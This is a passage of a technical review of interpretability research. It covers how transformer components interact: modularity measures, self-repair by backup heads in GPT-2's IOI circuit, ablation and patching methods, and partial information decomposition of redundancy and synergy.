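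An AND or OR label also doesn't identify what an edge interacts with. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* proves that the difference between a component's noising and denoising effects is its interaction with everything that bypasses it. By the same reasoning, an AND label shows only that an edge needs something else. To identify its partner, researchers have to remove edges in pairs, which Chen and colleagues did only for edges into the same component.

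### Defining modules by the information they exchange

*Selection Theorems*, a series of forum posts by a team that started work at AI Safety Camp in 2022, covers how to measure modularity and what causes it. The team treats a network as modular if more information passes within its parts than between them. They want a measure based on this exchange of information because Q and the n-cut use only weights.

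The amount of information can differ greatly from the number of values sent. Suppose later neurons respond only to whether a neuron is active. A neuron that is active on half of all inputs then sends 1 bit, while one that is active on nine inputs out of ten sends only 0.47 bits, because its state is easier to guess.

The usual measure of how much two components B and C have in common is their mutual information:

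I(B; C) = sum over b and c of P(b) × P(c | b) × log₂[P(c | b) ÷ P(c)]

Here b and c are values of the components B and C, and P(c | b) is the probability of c when B has the value b. Mutual information measures what B and C share, and they can share information without either sending it to the other. Suppose a network counts ducks and shadows in two separate parts. If ducks cast many of the shadows, the two counts will have high mutual information although the parts never communicate.

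The team's solution is to intervene on B, setting it to values drawn from its normal range regardless of the network's input, and to record how C responds. In the formula, P(c | b) becomes the probability of c after setting B to b. Changing the duck count would not affect the shadow count, so the exchange would be zero.

To find two modules, one would look for the division of the network with the least exchange between its halves. The modularity score would be the average exchange over all divisions, divided by this minimum. The team had not proved the measure right and had checked it only on a coin-toss thought experiment. Trying every division is infeasible in a real network, so they suggest sampling some divisions and searching for the one with the least exchange.

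Information exchange is no better than weight at predicting the sign of an interaction. Two components that carry copies of the same signal to an OR gate exchange no information, and their interaction term is −1. Two independent components that feed an AND gate also exchange no information, but their interaction term is +1.

A boundary between modules is more informative. If components in different modules both affect a later unit, that unit belongs to one of the modules, so a signal from the other module has to cross the boundary to reach it. Two modules that don't influence each other can interact only where their outputs are combined.

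The proposed measure can be zero even when one component strongly influences another. Suppose C is 1 when exactly one of A and B is 1, and A is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Setting B to either value leaves C equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the measure is zero between B and C, even though changing B with A fixed always changes C. Setting A and B together would reveal the bit of information that the measure misses.

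### Interactions that every pair has

Even unrelated components interact slightly in most transformers, because normalisation rescales the whole residual stream. Suppose the stream has length 10, and two components each add a vector of length 1, at right angles to the stream and to each other. A later unit reads only the first component's direction. After normalisation, it receives 1/√102 ≈ 0.0990 when both components are present and 1/√101 ≈ 0.0995 when only the first is. The interaction term is therefore −0.0005, about 0.5% of the first component's effect. If the two added vectors have length 5 instead, the interaction term is almost 9% of that effect.

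The softmax in an attention head has a similar effect. Its outputs sum to 1, so more attention to one position means less for the others. Measuring probabilities instead of logits can also create interactions of either sign. If two components each add 1 to the logit difference between two answers, their interaction term for the logit difference is zero. Their interaction term for the probability of the first answer is −0.08 if the logit difference starts at 0 and +0.04 if it starts at −4.

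A nonzero interaction term is therefore weak evidence that two components work together, and it should be compared with the terms for pairs that have no known relationship. Those terms may be small for logits, at least on the well-studied IOI task. *Conditional Co-Ablation* found that the effects of a random set of heads, equal in number to the name-movers and their backups, were approximately additive on that task.

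### Four predictions

The table gives four predictions for a network divided into modules. They are inferences from the small units above and have not been established for trained networks.

| | Prediction | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Interactions are stronger within modules than between them | Pairs in the same module interact no more strongly than comparable pairs in different modules |
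| 2 | Components in series are synergistic, and substitutes are redundant | Knowing how two components are connected does not help to predict the sign |
| 3 | Holding the path between two modules fixed removes the interaction between them | The interaction remains |
| 4 | The pattern holds when the inputs change | On new inputs, interactions are no stronger within modules than between them |

For the first prediction, "comparable" pairs should have individual effects of similar size and come from similar layers. Components that send large signals will tend to have large interactions regardless of module, so a method could appear to succeed just because it groups influential components together. Random modules of the same sizes would provide a null model.

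Early evidence is mixed, and it comes from studies that did not group components by their weights. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studied a transformer that classifies sprays of particles and found that heads interacted strongly within clusters but hardly at all between them. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) studied a model of gene activity and found that removing three features together had 59% of the sum of their individual effects when they belonged to one biological pathway, and 56% in the only set that crossed pathways.

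Pairwise scores can also miss interactions among larger groups. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* considers a model that reports whether an odd number of three random bits are 1. Removing a bit means replacing it with a random one. The squared error is 0 when all three bits are present and averages ½ otherwise. If performance is the negative of the error, any two bits have an interaction term of +½ when the third is present and 0 when it is not. The Shapley interaction index spreads this effect over the pairs, but some indices, including Faith-Shap, give every pair a score of zero because the effect needs all three bits. With those indices, a module like this could appear to have no internal interactions.

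The second prediction is circular if researchers call two components substitutes because their interaction term is negative. They need separate evidence that the components are substitutes, such as two heads reading the same signal and writing it in the same direction. The prediction also requires both components to help with the task. It does not give a clear sign for the interaction term when a pair is connected in both ways, as the duplicate-token and induction heads in the IOI circuit are.

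The third prediction depends on what "present" means. In the series example, v(only second) is 0 because the second component has lost its input. If the experimenter freezes that input at its normal value, v(only second) becomes 1, and the interaction term becomes 1 − 0 − 1 + 0 = 0.

Freezing every path between two modules would always remove the interaction between them, except for any that arises where their outputs are combined. A useful test would freeze only the few strong edges that the graph identifies, and compare the result with freezing the same number of other edges. It would also hold the normalisation scale fixed and measure logits, so that interactions caused by the architecture don't count against the prediction.

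The fourth prediction is about the strength of interactions within and between modules, so it can hold even if the signs of individual interactions change, as they did in the unit with a varying background. The prediction is firmest for a grouping based only on weights, because that grouping is the same for every input. A grouping based on joint use might reasonably change with the data.

Any comparison between sets of inputs also has to use similar corruptions. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* found that interactions grow with the distance between a component's original and replacement activations. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the correlation between the noising and denoising rankings of the heads was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt only swapped the two names, but 0.509 when the prompt was changed more drastically. An apparent change in a network's module structure could therefore come from the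 choice of corruption.

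## Measuring interactions by removing components together

If components interact, the damage from removing one depends partly on how the rest of the network responds, so it can be much smaller or larger than the component's own contribution. To test predictions about interactions, researchers have to remove components together or stop the others from responding to the removal.

### Why removing one component misleads

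When researchers remove the name mover heads from GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, other heads make up for most of the lost performance. This is called self-repair, or the Hydra effect.

*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) compares self-repair to preemption, a long-standing puzzle in the philosophy of causation. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at the same bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later, so her throw made no difference to whether the bottle broke.

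In preemption, component B sends nothing while component A works, but sends A's signal if A fails. When two causes act at once, A and B both send the signal all the time, to a unit that needs only one of them.

| Intervention | Output if B is on standby | Output if both are always on |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Remove A | 1 | 1 |
| Remove B | 1 | 1 |
| Remove both | 0 | 0 |
| Remove A and hold B at its original value | 0 | 1 |

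The interaction term is −1 in both networks, and their results differ only in the last row. Holding a standby component silent reveals A's contribution and makes the interaction term 1 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 0. This is the third of the four earlier predictions, that fixing the path between two components removes their interaction. Holding an always-on component in place leaves the interaction term unchanged, because the interaction arises where the two signals meet.

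*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* shows that single-head scores can be badly misleading. Noising name-mover head 9.9 alone lowers the logit difference by 0.294, which ranks it 12th of the model's 144 heads, but denoising it alone raises the logit difference by 2.575, which ranks it first. The first effect minus the second, −2.281, is the head's interaction with the rest of the model.

Denoising misses some heads that noising finds. Noising ranks all nine of the circuit's previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads in the top 26, but denoising ranks only one of them that high. Restoring one of these heads has little effect while the heads that use its signal are still corrupted.

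Backup heads are also not the only source of self-repair. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* measured how much several heads help or harm the task before and after removing the name movers:

| Head | Role | Effect with name movers | Effect without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.2 | Backup name-mover | +0.05 | +0.31 |
| 11.2 | Backup name-mover | −0.36 | +0.24 |
| 10.7 | Negative name-mover | −1.25 | +0.27 |

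The largest change came from a head that stopped being harmful, not from a backup. Two other backups, heads 10.6 and 11.9, gained 0.10 and 0.07.

This matters for the second prediction, that substitutes are redundant. Wang and colleagues identified the eight backups by their effects after removing the name movers, so using their redundancy to support the prediction would be circular. Four of the eight also behave like name movers, which is independent evidence that they could be substitutes. But removing the name movers changed the effect of three of those four by at most 0.02, so heads can behave similarly without substituting for each other.

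### Holding later components in place

Vaidyanathan and colleagues deal with preemption by holding some later components at their original values. They call these components witnesses, and measure an effect in four steps:

1. Run the model on an original prompt and an alternative one, saving the activations from both. For IOI, the alternative replaces the second mention of the repeated name with a third name.
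2. Run the original prompt again, giving a chosen set of heads their values from the alternative prompt.
3. Pin the witnesses, which are downstream of those heads, to their values from the original prompt.
4. Let everything else recompute, and measure how far the logit difference falls.

The score is therefore

witnessed effect = Y(original) − Y(original, with set M patched and witnesses W pinned)

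where Y is the logit difference. A denoising version starts from the alternative prompt, restores M to its original values and pins the witnesses to their alternative ones.

Researchers rarely know in advance which heads to pin, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues average the score over many choices of M and W. They call the result the witness-integrated set effect. Patching sets of heads can reveal some of the same interactions as pinning. For example, if a name mover and its backup are both in M, the backup cannot compensate, so their joint effect appears even without witnesses.

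In the IOI circuit, the backups score higher than the name movers under ordinary noising (0.74 versus 0.14) but lower under the witness-integrated score (0.60 versus 1.16). Layer order probably explains the ordinary ranking. A head can respond only to changes in earlier layers, and most backups come after most name movers, so the backups can compensate for the name movers more easily than the reverse.

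This partly supports the third prediction. Pinning later heads reveals more of the name movers' effect, as it should if the compensation passes through those heads. But an average over many witness sets doesn't isolate one path or show that the interaction disappears when that path is fixed.

### Learning which sets to remove

Even a small model has too many sets of heads to test them all. JuntaLearner, the search algorithm in *Slaying the Hydra*, learns which sets are worth testing. It gives every head a trainable score, and all the scores start equal. At each step it

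- adds random noise to the scores and selects the k heads with the highest totals,
- patches those heads, pins any witnesses, and measures the damage, and
- adjusts the scores so that it will select damaging sets more often.

The set size k shrinks during training, and in GPT-2 small it goes from 20 to 10, 6, 3 and finally 1. Large sets can reveal damage that appears only when several heads are patched together, and small sets help show which of those heads were responsible. Selecting a head is all or nothing, so the algorithm calculates gradients using a smooth approximation of the selection.

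JuntaLearner ranks heads by adding up the gradients recorded during training, with a cap to keep a single unusual step from determining a head's rank. It doesn't use the final scores because its optimiser rescales each update, so a head with a large effect on a few steps can end with the same score as one with a small effect on every step.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested the rankings on GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The five tasks were IOI, subject–verb agreement, two-digit addition, continuing a repeated sequence, and tracking which object is in which box. They took circuits of different sizes from the top of each ranking and used three measures, giving more weight to small circuits:

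- Necessity is how much performance the model loses when the circuit is patched.
- Faithfulness is how much performance remains when everything outside the circuit is patched.
- Specificity is the damage that patching the circuit does to its own task, minus the average damage to the other tasks.

| Method | Necessity | Faithfulness | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, best settings for each task and measure | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
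| JuntaLearner, one group of settings per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Exact patching, one head at a time | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Edge attribution patching, a gradient estimate | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| The same with integrated gradients | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Matryoshka Attribution, which learns by patching everything outside the circuit | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |

JuntaLearner clearly beats the gradient estimates, but with fixed settings it is at most 0.01 ahead of patching one head at a time, which ignores interactions. The tuned version does better, but its result is the best of 24 to 76 configurations for each model and task, which exaggerates its advantage.

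The fixed settings also pin no witnesses, so their results are not evidence for pinning. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used a statistical model of their training runs to estimate what each setting contributes. Pinning every eligible witness slightly lowered all three measures in GPT-2 and Llama. In Qwen3, it raised specificity but lowered the other two. The researchers suggest that Qwen3 may have many backup heads that serve several tasks, but they did not investigate this.

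The paper treats the benefit of starting with large sets of heads as the clearest sign that interactions matter. Starting with large sets and shrinking them did better than using single heads on every measure in every model, but each of the nine estimated differences was smaller than its standard deviation, so the evidence is weak.

JuntaLearner is faster than exact patching on large models because the computation it needs does not grow with the number of heads. Training on Llama took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for exact patching. On the two smaller models, training was two to eight times slower than exact patching. The main experiments covered only attention heads. A more serious limit for testing predictions about interactions is that JuntaLearner ranks individual heads and does not report which of them interact.

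### Finding the backups for a given set

*Conditional Co-Ablation* asks which heads become more important after a particular set is removed. A researcher supplies the set, and the method, CoAx, scores every other head by

growth = size of the head's effect with the set removed − size of its effect in the intact model

The effect of removing a head is the resulting change in the logits. Its size is the variance of this change across the vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's token probabilities and averaged over prompts and positions. Adding the same amount to every logit therefore counts as no effect, as it should, since the probabilities don't change. Calculating the size also doesn't require the correct answer to the task.

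If the supplied set contains one head, the change in another head's effect on a logit equals their interaction term with the sign reversed. If it contains several, the change is the sum of all interactions between the other head and heads in the set, including those that involve three or more heads. CoAx computes this sum with two runs per candidate head, without testing every combination.

The growth score compares only the sizes of effects, so it doesn't distinguish a head that starts to help from one that starts to harm. A head like 10.7 would probably also get a low score because its harmful effect shrinks when the name movers are removed, even though that reduction in harm is part of the repair.

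Given the three IOI name movers, CoAx ranked the other 141 heads with an AUROC of 0.941 for finding the eight known backups. The best method that used only the intact model reached 0.665, and the best that used only the model without its name movers reached 0.767. As a control, the researchers instead removed 16 other trios of heads from similar layers whose removal did similar damage. The AUROC fell to 0.40, so the score depends on which heads are missing and not just on how badly the model is damaged.

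They also checked whether normalisation was responsible, since it makes almost all components interact slightly. Holding its scale fixed raised the AUROC to 0.983, because it reduced the growth of unrelated heads more than the growth of the backups.

Another test froze the backups at their original outputs after removing the name movers. Without freezing, the backups' direct contribution to the logit margin rose from 0.57 to 1.68, and the margin fell by only 0.28. With freezing, the margin fell by 0.85, about three times as much. This test supports the third prediction more directly than the witness averages do because it freezes a specific group of heads, but it doesn't measure how much interaction remains.

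CoAx's own top eight heads accounted for even more of the repair. Freezing them lowered the margin by 0.90, compared with 0.27 for eight random heads, although the random result varied widely. Adding them to an incomplete circuit also brought its response to losing the name movers closer to the full model's. The gap between the two responses fell from 0.47 to 0.24, whereas adding random heads instead gave a gap of 0.50.

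The paper's evidence is weaker for its claim that removing CoAx's eight heads closely matches removing the known backups. The resulting logit margins differed by 0.99, compared with 1.24 for random heads, and the original margin was only 2.57. The output probabilities matched more closely.

Outside the IOI backups, 12 tests covering four kinds of heads compared CoAx's scores with measured repair. The two rankings agreed more than chance in 11 tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other language models, adding the heads selected by CoAx to a circuit of induction heads always worked better than adding random heads, but it worked better than adding the model's next induction heads in only five.

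### Giving synergy and redundancy separate scores

Interactions with opposite signs can cancel in a total. The unit described earlier, which limits its output to between 0 and 1, has an interaction term of +1 when its background input is −1, and −1 when the background input is 0. If the two backgrounds are equally common, the average is zero, the same as for components that do not interact.

*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* argues for separate scores and introduces Stochastic Hi-Fi, a method for calculating them. The method takes its three categories, unique, redundant and synergistic, from partial information decomposition, but measures gains in performance instead of information.

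Let C be the set of other components that are present, known as the context. The gain from component i in that context is

gain(i, C) = v(C with i) − v(C)

Let π be the gain when no other component is present. Then

U (unique) = smallest gain in any context

R (redundant) = π − U

S (synergistic) = largest gain in any context − π

The three add up to the largest gain. A component is redundant if other components can make it less useful than it is alone, and synergistic if they can make it more useful. U can be negative because a component may be harmful in some contexts.

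For a pair of components, the method calculates the interaction term Δ in every context:

pair synergy = largest value of Δ, or 0 if Δ is never positive

pair redundancy = largest value of −Δ, or 0 if Δ is never negative

In the example with two backgrounds, both pair scores are 1.

The paper's main proof uses the three-bit function from the previous section, which computes whether an odd number of bits are 1. Adding a bit lowers the average squared error by ½ if the other two are already present, and otherwise has no effect. Each bit's value is therefore all synergy, with U = 0, R = 0 and S = ½.

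An index with one signed number per pair can't represent this. Faith-Shap gives every pair zero. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair +¼ or −¼, depending on the input, which makes some pairs look synergistic and others redundant even though the effect comes from all three bits together.

The proof is limited to functions whose effects appear only among three or more parts, which is narrower than the paper's title may suggest. The paper does not claim that single scores always fail. The three-way split also loses information, because it shows that a bit is synergistic but not how many other bits it needs. For example, a function of just two bits that reports whether exactly one is 1 gives each bit the same scores of 0, 0 and ½.

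A set of n components has 2ⁿ subsets, so Stochastic Hi-Fi samples subsets for larger problems. It uses the same replacement values for all four runs in an interaction term, which usually makes random errors cancel. Sampling subsets can miss the context in which a component is least useful and so overstate its unique contribution.

### Ten IOI heads in every combination

For IOI, the paper uses only ten heads, so it can test all 1,024 subsets instead of sampling them. The ten are the three name movers, the four S-inhibition heads, induction head 5.5, duplicate-token head 3.0 and previous-token head 4.11. The paper mean-ablates each subset and measures the logit difference. This gives each pair of heads 256 contexts, one for each subset of the other eight heads.

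| Roles of the two heads | Pairs | Mean synergy | Mean redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name-mover and name-mover | 3 | 0.272 | 0.165 |
| S-inhibition and S-inhibition | 6 | 0.200 | 0.039 |
| Induction and S-inhibition | 4 | 0.383 | 0.003 |
| Duplicate-token and S-inhibition | 4 | 0.266 | 0.000 |
| Induction and previous-token | 1 | 0.282 | 0.000 |
| Duplicate-token and induction | 1 | 0.000 | 0.226 |

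These results fit the prediction that components in series are synergistic. Induction and duplicate-token heads feed the S-inhibition heads, and previous-token heads feed the induction heads. All three combinations show clear synergy and almost no redundancy. The duplicate-token and induction heads are redundant, as one might expect because they share a position signal, but that result comes from a single pair of heads.

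The paper describes pairs of heads that share a role as "redundancy-dominated", which contradicts its own table. Pairs of name movers and pairs of S-inhibition heads both score higher for synergy than for redundancy, and the only combination with more redundancy than synergy joins two different roles.

Each score is a maximum over 256 contexts, so even the higher synergy scores don't show that these pairs are usually synergistic. If Δ is −0.1 in 255 contexts and +0.3 in the other, the pair gets a synergy of 0.3 and a redundancy of 0.1, although it is almost always redundant. Many of the contexts also leave out much of the circuit, so the highest score may come from a state that the model is never in. It would help to report Δ with all the other heads present, and how often it is positive or negative across contexts.

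The ten heads also include none of the eight backup heads, which stay active throughout. The backups can compensate whenever name movers are removed, and this affects every score involving a name mover.

The signs are somewhat uncertain. The paper says it uses the negative logit difference as the loss, which gives Δ the same sign as the interaction term. But it also says that a head's standalone gain, π, equals the score from ablating that head alone. This would be true if the subsets contained the removed heads and the loss were the logit difference rather than its negative. In that case, the synergy and redundancy labels would have to be swapped.

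The scores for individual heads add to the doubt about the labels. For name-mover 9.6, U is −1.214, R is 1.368 and S is 0.038, so its largest gain in any context is 0.19, which is surprisingly small for a head that copies the right name to the output. The labels are probably right as printed, because *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* found the same sign for S-inhibition heads and the heads that feed them, but this evidence is only indirect.

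### Fifteen pairs in a jet tagger

The particle-physics study mentioned earlier, *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, appears to offer a much clearer test of whether interactions are stronger within groups. It trained a 1.3-million-parameter transformer to recognise jets (sprays of particles) that come from top quarks. It identified six important heads among the 16 in the model's particle-attention layers, then removed each of the six alone and each of their 15 pairs.

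The heads form two clusters based on the cosine similarity of their average outputs. Heads 0.1 and 0.2 have a similarity of 0.92, and heads 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3 have similarities of 0.81 to 0.95 with one another. Similarities between the two clusters are below 0.15. Head 3.3 belongs to neither cluster.

| Pair | Joint damage | Sum of single damages | Interaction term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.2 | 0.732 | 2.244 | +1.512 |
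| 1.0 and 1.3 | 0.738 | 2.236 | +1.498 |
| 1.1 and 1.3 | 0.638 | 2.136 | +1.498 |
| 1.0 and 1.1 | 0.638 | 1.375 | +0.738 |
| 0.1 with each head in layers 1 and 3 | 1.725 to 2.570 | 2.057 to 3.011 | +0.307 to +0.441 |
| 0.2 with each head in layer 1 | 1.293 to 2.250 | 1.369 to 2.230 | −0.020 to +0.177 |
| 3.3 with each of the other four heads | 1.151 to 2.019 | 1.182 to 2.043 | −0.002 to +0.131 |

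Damage here means the drop in the average logit difference for top-quark jets. Removing components from the same cluster together does far less damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone. For components in different clusters, the joint damage is nearly equal to that sum, apart from moderate interactions that involve head 0.1.

Within clusters, removing two heads together does less damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone, so the interaction terms are positive, as they are for an AND gate. The paper calls this pattern redundancy and explains that when one head is missing, the other partly compensates. But compensation would make the joint damage exceed the sum, because removing one head would be nearly harmless and removing both would be much worse, as with a name mover and a true backup.

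The AND-like reading has problems too. The sums in the table imply that removing head 0.1 alone causes 1.51 of damage, while removing head 0.2 alone or both heads together causes 0.73. If these figures are right, removing head 0.1 makes no difference once head 0.2 is gone, and removing head 0.2 when head 0.1 is already missing restores about half of the lost performance.

In all four pairs within clusters, the joint damage equals the smaller of the two single damages to within rounding. A trained network is unlikely to produce this coincidence four times. The most likely explanation is that the experiment removed only one head in each of these pairs. The study removes a head by setting its scaling weight to zero. If the code also reset the other scaling weights in that layer each time, removing the second head would have restored the first. This would affect only pairs in the same layer,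 and the four pairs within clusters are the only ones that share a layer.

This explanation is an inference from the published figures, and someone would have to repeat the experiment to confirm it. Until then, the apparent difference between pairs in the same cluster and pairs in different clusters should not count as support for the first prediction.

The 11 pairs in different layers don't have this problem. For each pair, the study also measured a path effect, which is how much patching the earlier head changes the later head's output. Head 0.1 is in the four pairs with the strongest path effects and in the four with the largest interaction terms, which are all positive. Across the 11 pairs, the rank correlation between path effect and interaction term is 0.84.

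This further supports the prediction that components in series are synergistic, and it suggests that the strength of an edge can help predict the size of an interaction. However, removing head 0.1 also does more damage than removing any other single head, so the size of its individual effect could explain part of the correlation. A substantial path effect also doesn't guarantee an interaction. Head 0.2 has a path effect of 0.85 on head 1.3, but their interaction term is only −0.02.

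### Interactions across the boundary of a circuit

The first prediction, that interactions are strongest within modules, has little support so far. In the ten-head experiment, average synergy was strongest between heads with different roles, which would be in different modules if each role were a module.

Treating the whole IOI circuit as one module doesn't give a clean boundary either. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* ablated the 26 circuit heads, the other 118 heads, and all 144 together:

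| Heads ablated | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 26 in the circuit | 4.75 |
| The other 118 | 1.44 |
| All 144 | 3.68 |

Removing every head does less damage than removing the circuit alone, because the other heads raise the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is present but lower it by 1.08 when the circuit is removed. The difference between these two effects, +2.52, is the interaction term between the two groups, and it is more than half the damage from removing the circuit.

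This doesn't refute the first prediction. Two large groups can have a strong total interaction even if most pairs of heads, one from each group, barely interact, and the experiment did not compare the circuit with random groups of 26 heads. But it means researchers cannot assume the rest of the model will behave normally when they remove a circuit.

The IOI roles came from earlier interventions, and the jet tagger's clusters were based on similar outputs. None of the groups in these experiments came from clustering weights or grouping components by joint use, so the first prediction remains untested for the modules it was meant for. The fourth prediction also remains untested, because none of these studies measured interactions within and between groups on one set of inputs and then checked whether the pattern held on another.

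## Information measures of redundancy and synergy

Ablation measures redundancy and synergy by their effects on performance, which can cancel out. Information theory can separate the two using only recorded activations. But activations depend on the data as well as the weights, so two components can look redundant just because their inputs are correlated.

### Dividing information between two sources

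Entropy measures how uncertain a variable is, in bits:

H(Y) = −sum over y of P(y) × log₂P(y)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. Mutual information, the earlier measure of what two components share, is how much learning X reduces the entropy of Y on average.

Mutual information shows how much two sources tell us about a target, but not whether they repeat or complement each other. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, introduced partial information decomposition (PID) to distinguish these cases. In a network, the sources might be the activations of two heads, and the target the model's answer. PID divides the information that sources X₁ and X₂ carry about a target Y into four parts:

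- R, the redundant information, which either source provides
- U₁ and U₂, the unique information, which only X₁ or only X₂ provides
- S, the synergistic information, which only the two together provide

The parts satisfy three equations:

I(X₁; Y) = R + U₁

I(X₂; Y) = R + U₂

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

Adding the first two and subtracting the third gives the co-information:

co-information = I(X₁; Y) + I(X₂; Y) − I(X₁, X₂; Y) = R − S

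If v is the information that the available components carry about Y, this is the interaction term with its sign reversed. Some papers keep the original sign and call the result interaction information. *Multivariate information measures* (2011) explains that a negative value in that convention means that redundancy exceeds synergy. In either convention, zero can mean that there is no redundancy or synergy, or that there are equal amounts of both.

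Three equations can't determine four unknowns, so researchers must also define one of the parts, usually redundancy. The simplest definition of redundancy, the minimum-information rule, sets R to the smaller of I(X₁; Y) and I(X₂; Y).

### Three gates

The table applies this rule to three gates. Every input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the inputs to XOR and AND are independent. All values are in bits.

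| Gate | Information from each input | Information from both | R | U₁ and U₂ | S | Co-information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR (1 if exactly one input is 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Two copies of one bit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| AND | 0.311 | 0.811 | 0.311 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.189 |

The AND gate outputs 1 a quarter of the time, so its output has an entropy of 0.811 bits. If one input is 0, the output must be 0. If that input is 1, the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. Learning one input therefore leaves an average of 0.5 bits of uncertainty, so that input provides 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits of information about the output.

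An OR gate has the same PID values as an AND gate, because swapping 0 and 1 in the inputs and output turns one gate into the other, and mutual information does not depend on how the values are labelled. The interaction term, however, is +1 for AND and −1 for OR, because an ablation fixes which value counts as "absent". The words "redundancy" and "synergy" therefore mean different things in PID and in ablation. For example, the two inputs to an OR gate are mostly synergistic under PID but redundant under ablation, since either input can replace the other.

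### Why definitions of redundancy disagree

*The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) counts at least 19 approaches to defining the parts and finds no consensus on which is best. *A Novel Approach to the Partial Information Decomposition* (Kolchinsky, 2019) compares several of them on the AND gate. The table gives the redundancy under five definitions, and the other values follow from the three equations.

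| Definition | R | U₁ and U₂ | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| BROJA, which compares how useful the sources are for making decisions | 0.311 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Information in a variable that each source determines exactly | 0 | 0.311 | 0.189 |
| Dependency constraints | 0.082 | 0.229 | 0.271 |
| Shared changes in surprise about the target | 0.104 | 0.207 | 0.293 |
| Pointwise PID, which scores each combination of values separately | 0.561 | −0.250 | 0.750 |

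A measure can also define synergy first. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) describes one that defines synergy as the most a signal can reveal about the output without revealing anything about either input alone. For the AND gate, the best signal is whether the inputs differ. If they do, the output must be 0, and if they don't, it is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The synergy is therefore 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits, rather than 0.5.

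Much of the disagreement is about whether independent inputs can be redundant. One view is that they can't, because they have no information in common. Harder, Salge and Polani (2012), in *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information*, argue that they can, since a 0 on either input of an AND gate guarantees that the output is 0. They call this mechanistic redundancy, because it comes from what the gate does, and distinguish it from source redundancy, which is already present in correlations between the inputs.

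The minimum-information rule is controversial because it compares how much information the sources provide but not what that information is. For example, when a gate outputs both of its inputs, and these are independent bits, each input seems to provide 1 bit of unique information. The rule instead gives 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy. This is a serious problem for testing modules, because two components that do separate jobs in separate modules could appear both redundant and synergistic.

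No definition can satisfy everyone's intuitions. James, Emenheiser and Crutchfield (2017), in *Unique Information via Dependency Constraints*, show that three attractive properties are incompatible:

- Two independent bits have no redundancy about a target that reports both.
- Mechanistic redundancy is possible.
- Replacing the target with a function of it can't increase redundancy.

The output of an AND gate is a function of its pair of inputs. If the inputs carry no redundant information about the pair, and taking a function of the pair can't create any, then they carry none about the output either. These two assumptions therefore rule out the mechanistic redundancy that Harder and colleagues find in the AND gate.

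One popular requirement for a redundancy measure, the identity axiom, is that the redundancy of two sources about a target that consists of both should equal the mutual information between them. Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) prove in *Reconsidering unique information* that, with three or more sources, no measure can satisfy this axiom and Williams and Beer's original ones while keeping every part non-negative.

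Allowing negative parts also causes problems. *Partial Information Decomposition for Continuous Variables based on Shared Exclusions* (2023) considers a target that depends on one source, and a second source that is independent of both. Its measure still gives substantial redundancy between the sources, and negative unique information from the irrelevant source cancels it exactly. Reporting only the redundancy would therefore link a component to a computation it plays no part in.

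### Larger groups and time series

O-information, written Ω, gives a single score for a group of n variables:

Ω = (n − 2) × H(all) + sum over i of [H(Xᵢ) − H(all except Xᵢ)]

The O-information, Ω, is positive if redundancy dominates and negative if synergy does. For three variables, Ω is H(all) plus the sum of [H(variable) − H(other two)] over the variables. For three copies of a fair bit, H(all) is 1 and each bracket is 1 − 1 = 0, so Ω is +1. For two independent fair bits and their XOR, H(all) is 2 and each bracket is 1 − 2 = −1, so Ω is 2 − 3 = −1.

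If we put these six variables in one group, Ω is zero, as it would be for six independent bits. Ω measures only the balance between redundancy and synergy, so Riedl and Rosas recommend reporting it alongside a measure of the group's total dependence. Ω also doesn't show which members of a group are responsible for the redundancy or synergy.

O-information (Ω) has no target variable. It measures how variables depend on each other, whether or not that dependence matters to the task, though the model's output can be included as one of the variables. With two sources and an output, Ω equals the co-information. Mechanistic Validity's *C06 — O-Information*, a guide to using the measure on circuits, predicts that removing a single head from a synergy-dominated circuit will do more damage than the head's individual contribution would suggest. Testing this prediction requires an ablation, since Ω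 measures only statistical dependence.

Integrated information decomposition (ΦID) extends PID to signals that change over time. Its sources are the current states of two components, and its target is their joint state a little later. In a language model, token positions can serve as the time steps. At each of the two times, information can be redundant, unique to the first component, unique to the second, or synergistic, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 terms.

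Persistent redundancy is information that is redundant at both times, as when two components hold the same random bit and keep it. Persistent synergy is information that is synergistic at both times. For example, two components might take new random values at each step, while whether the values match never changes. Neither component's value alone gives any information about the future, but together they determine whether the next two values will match, which is 1 bit of persistent synergy. The other terms describe information that changes type, such as information that only one component holds at first and both hold later.

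### Redundancy in the data or in the weights

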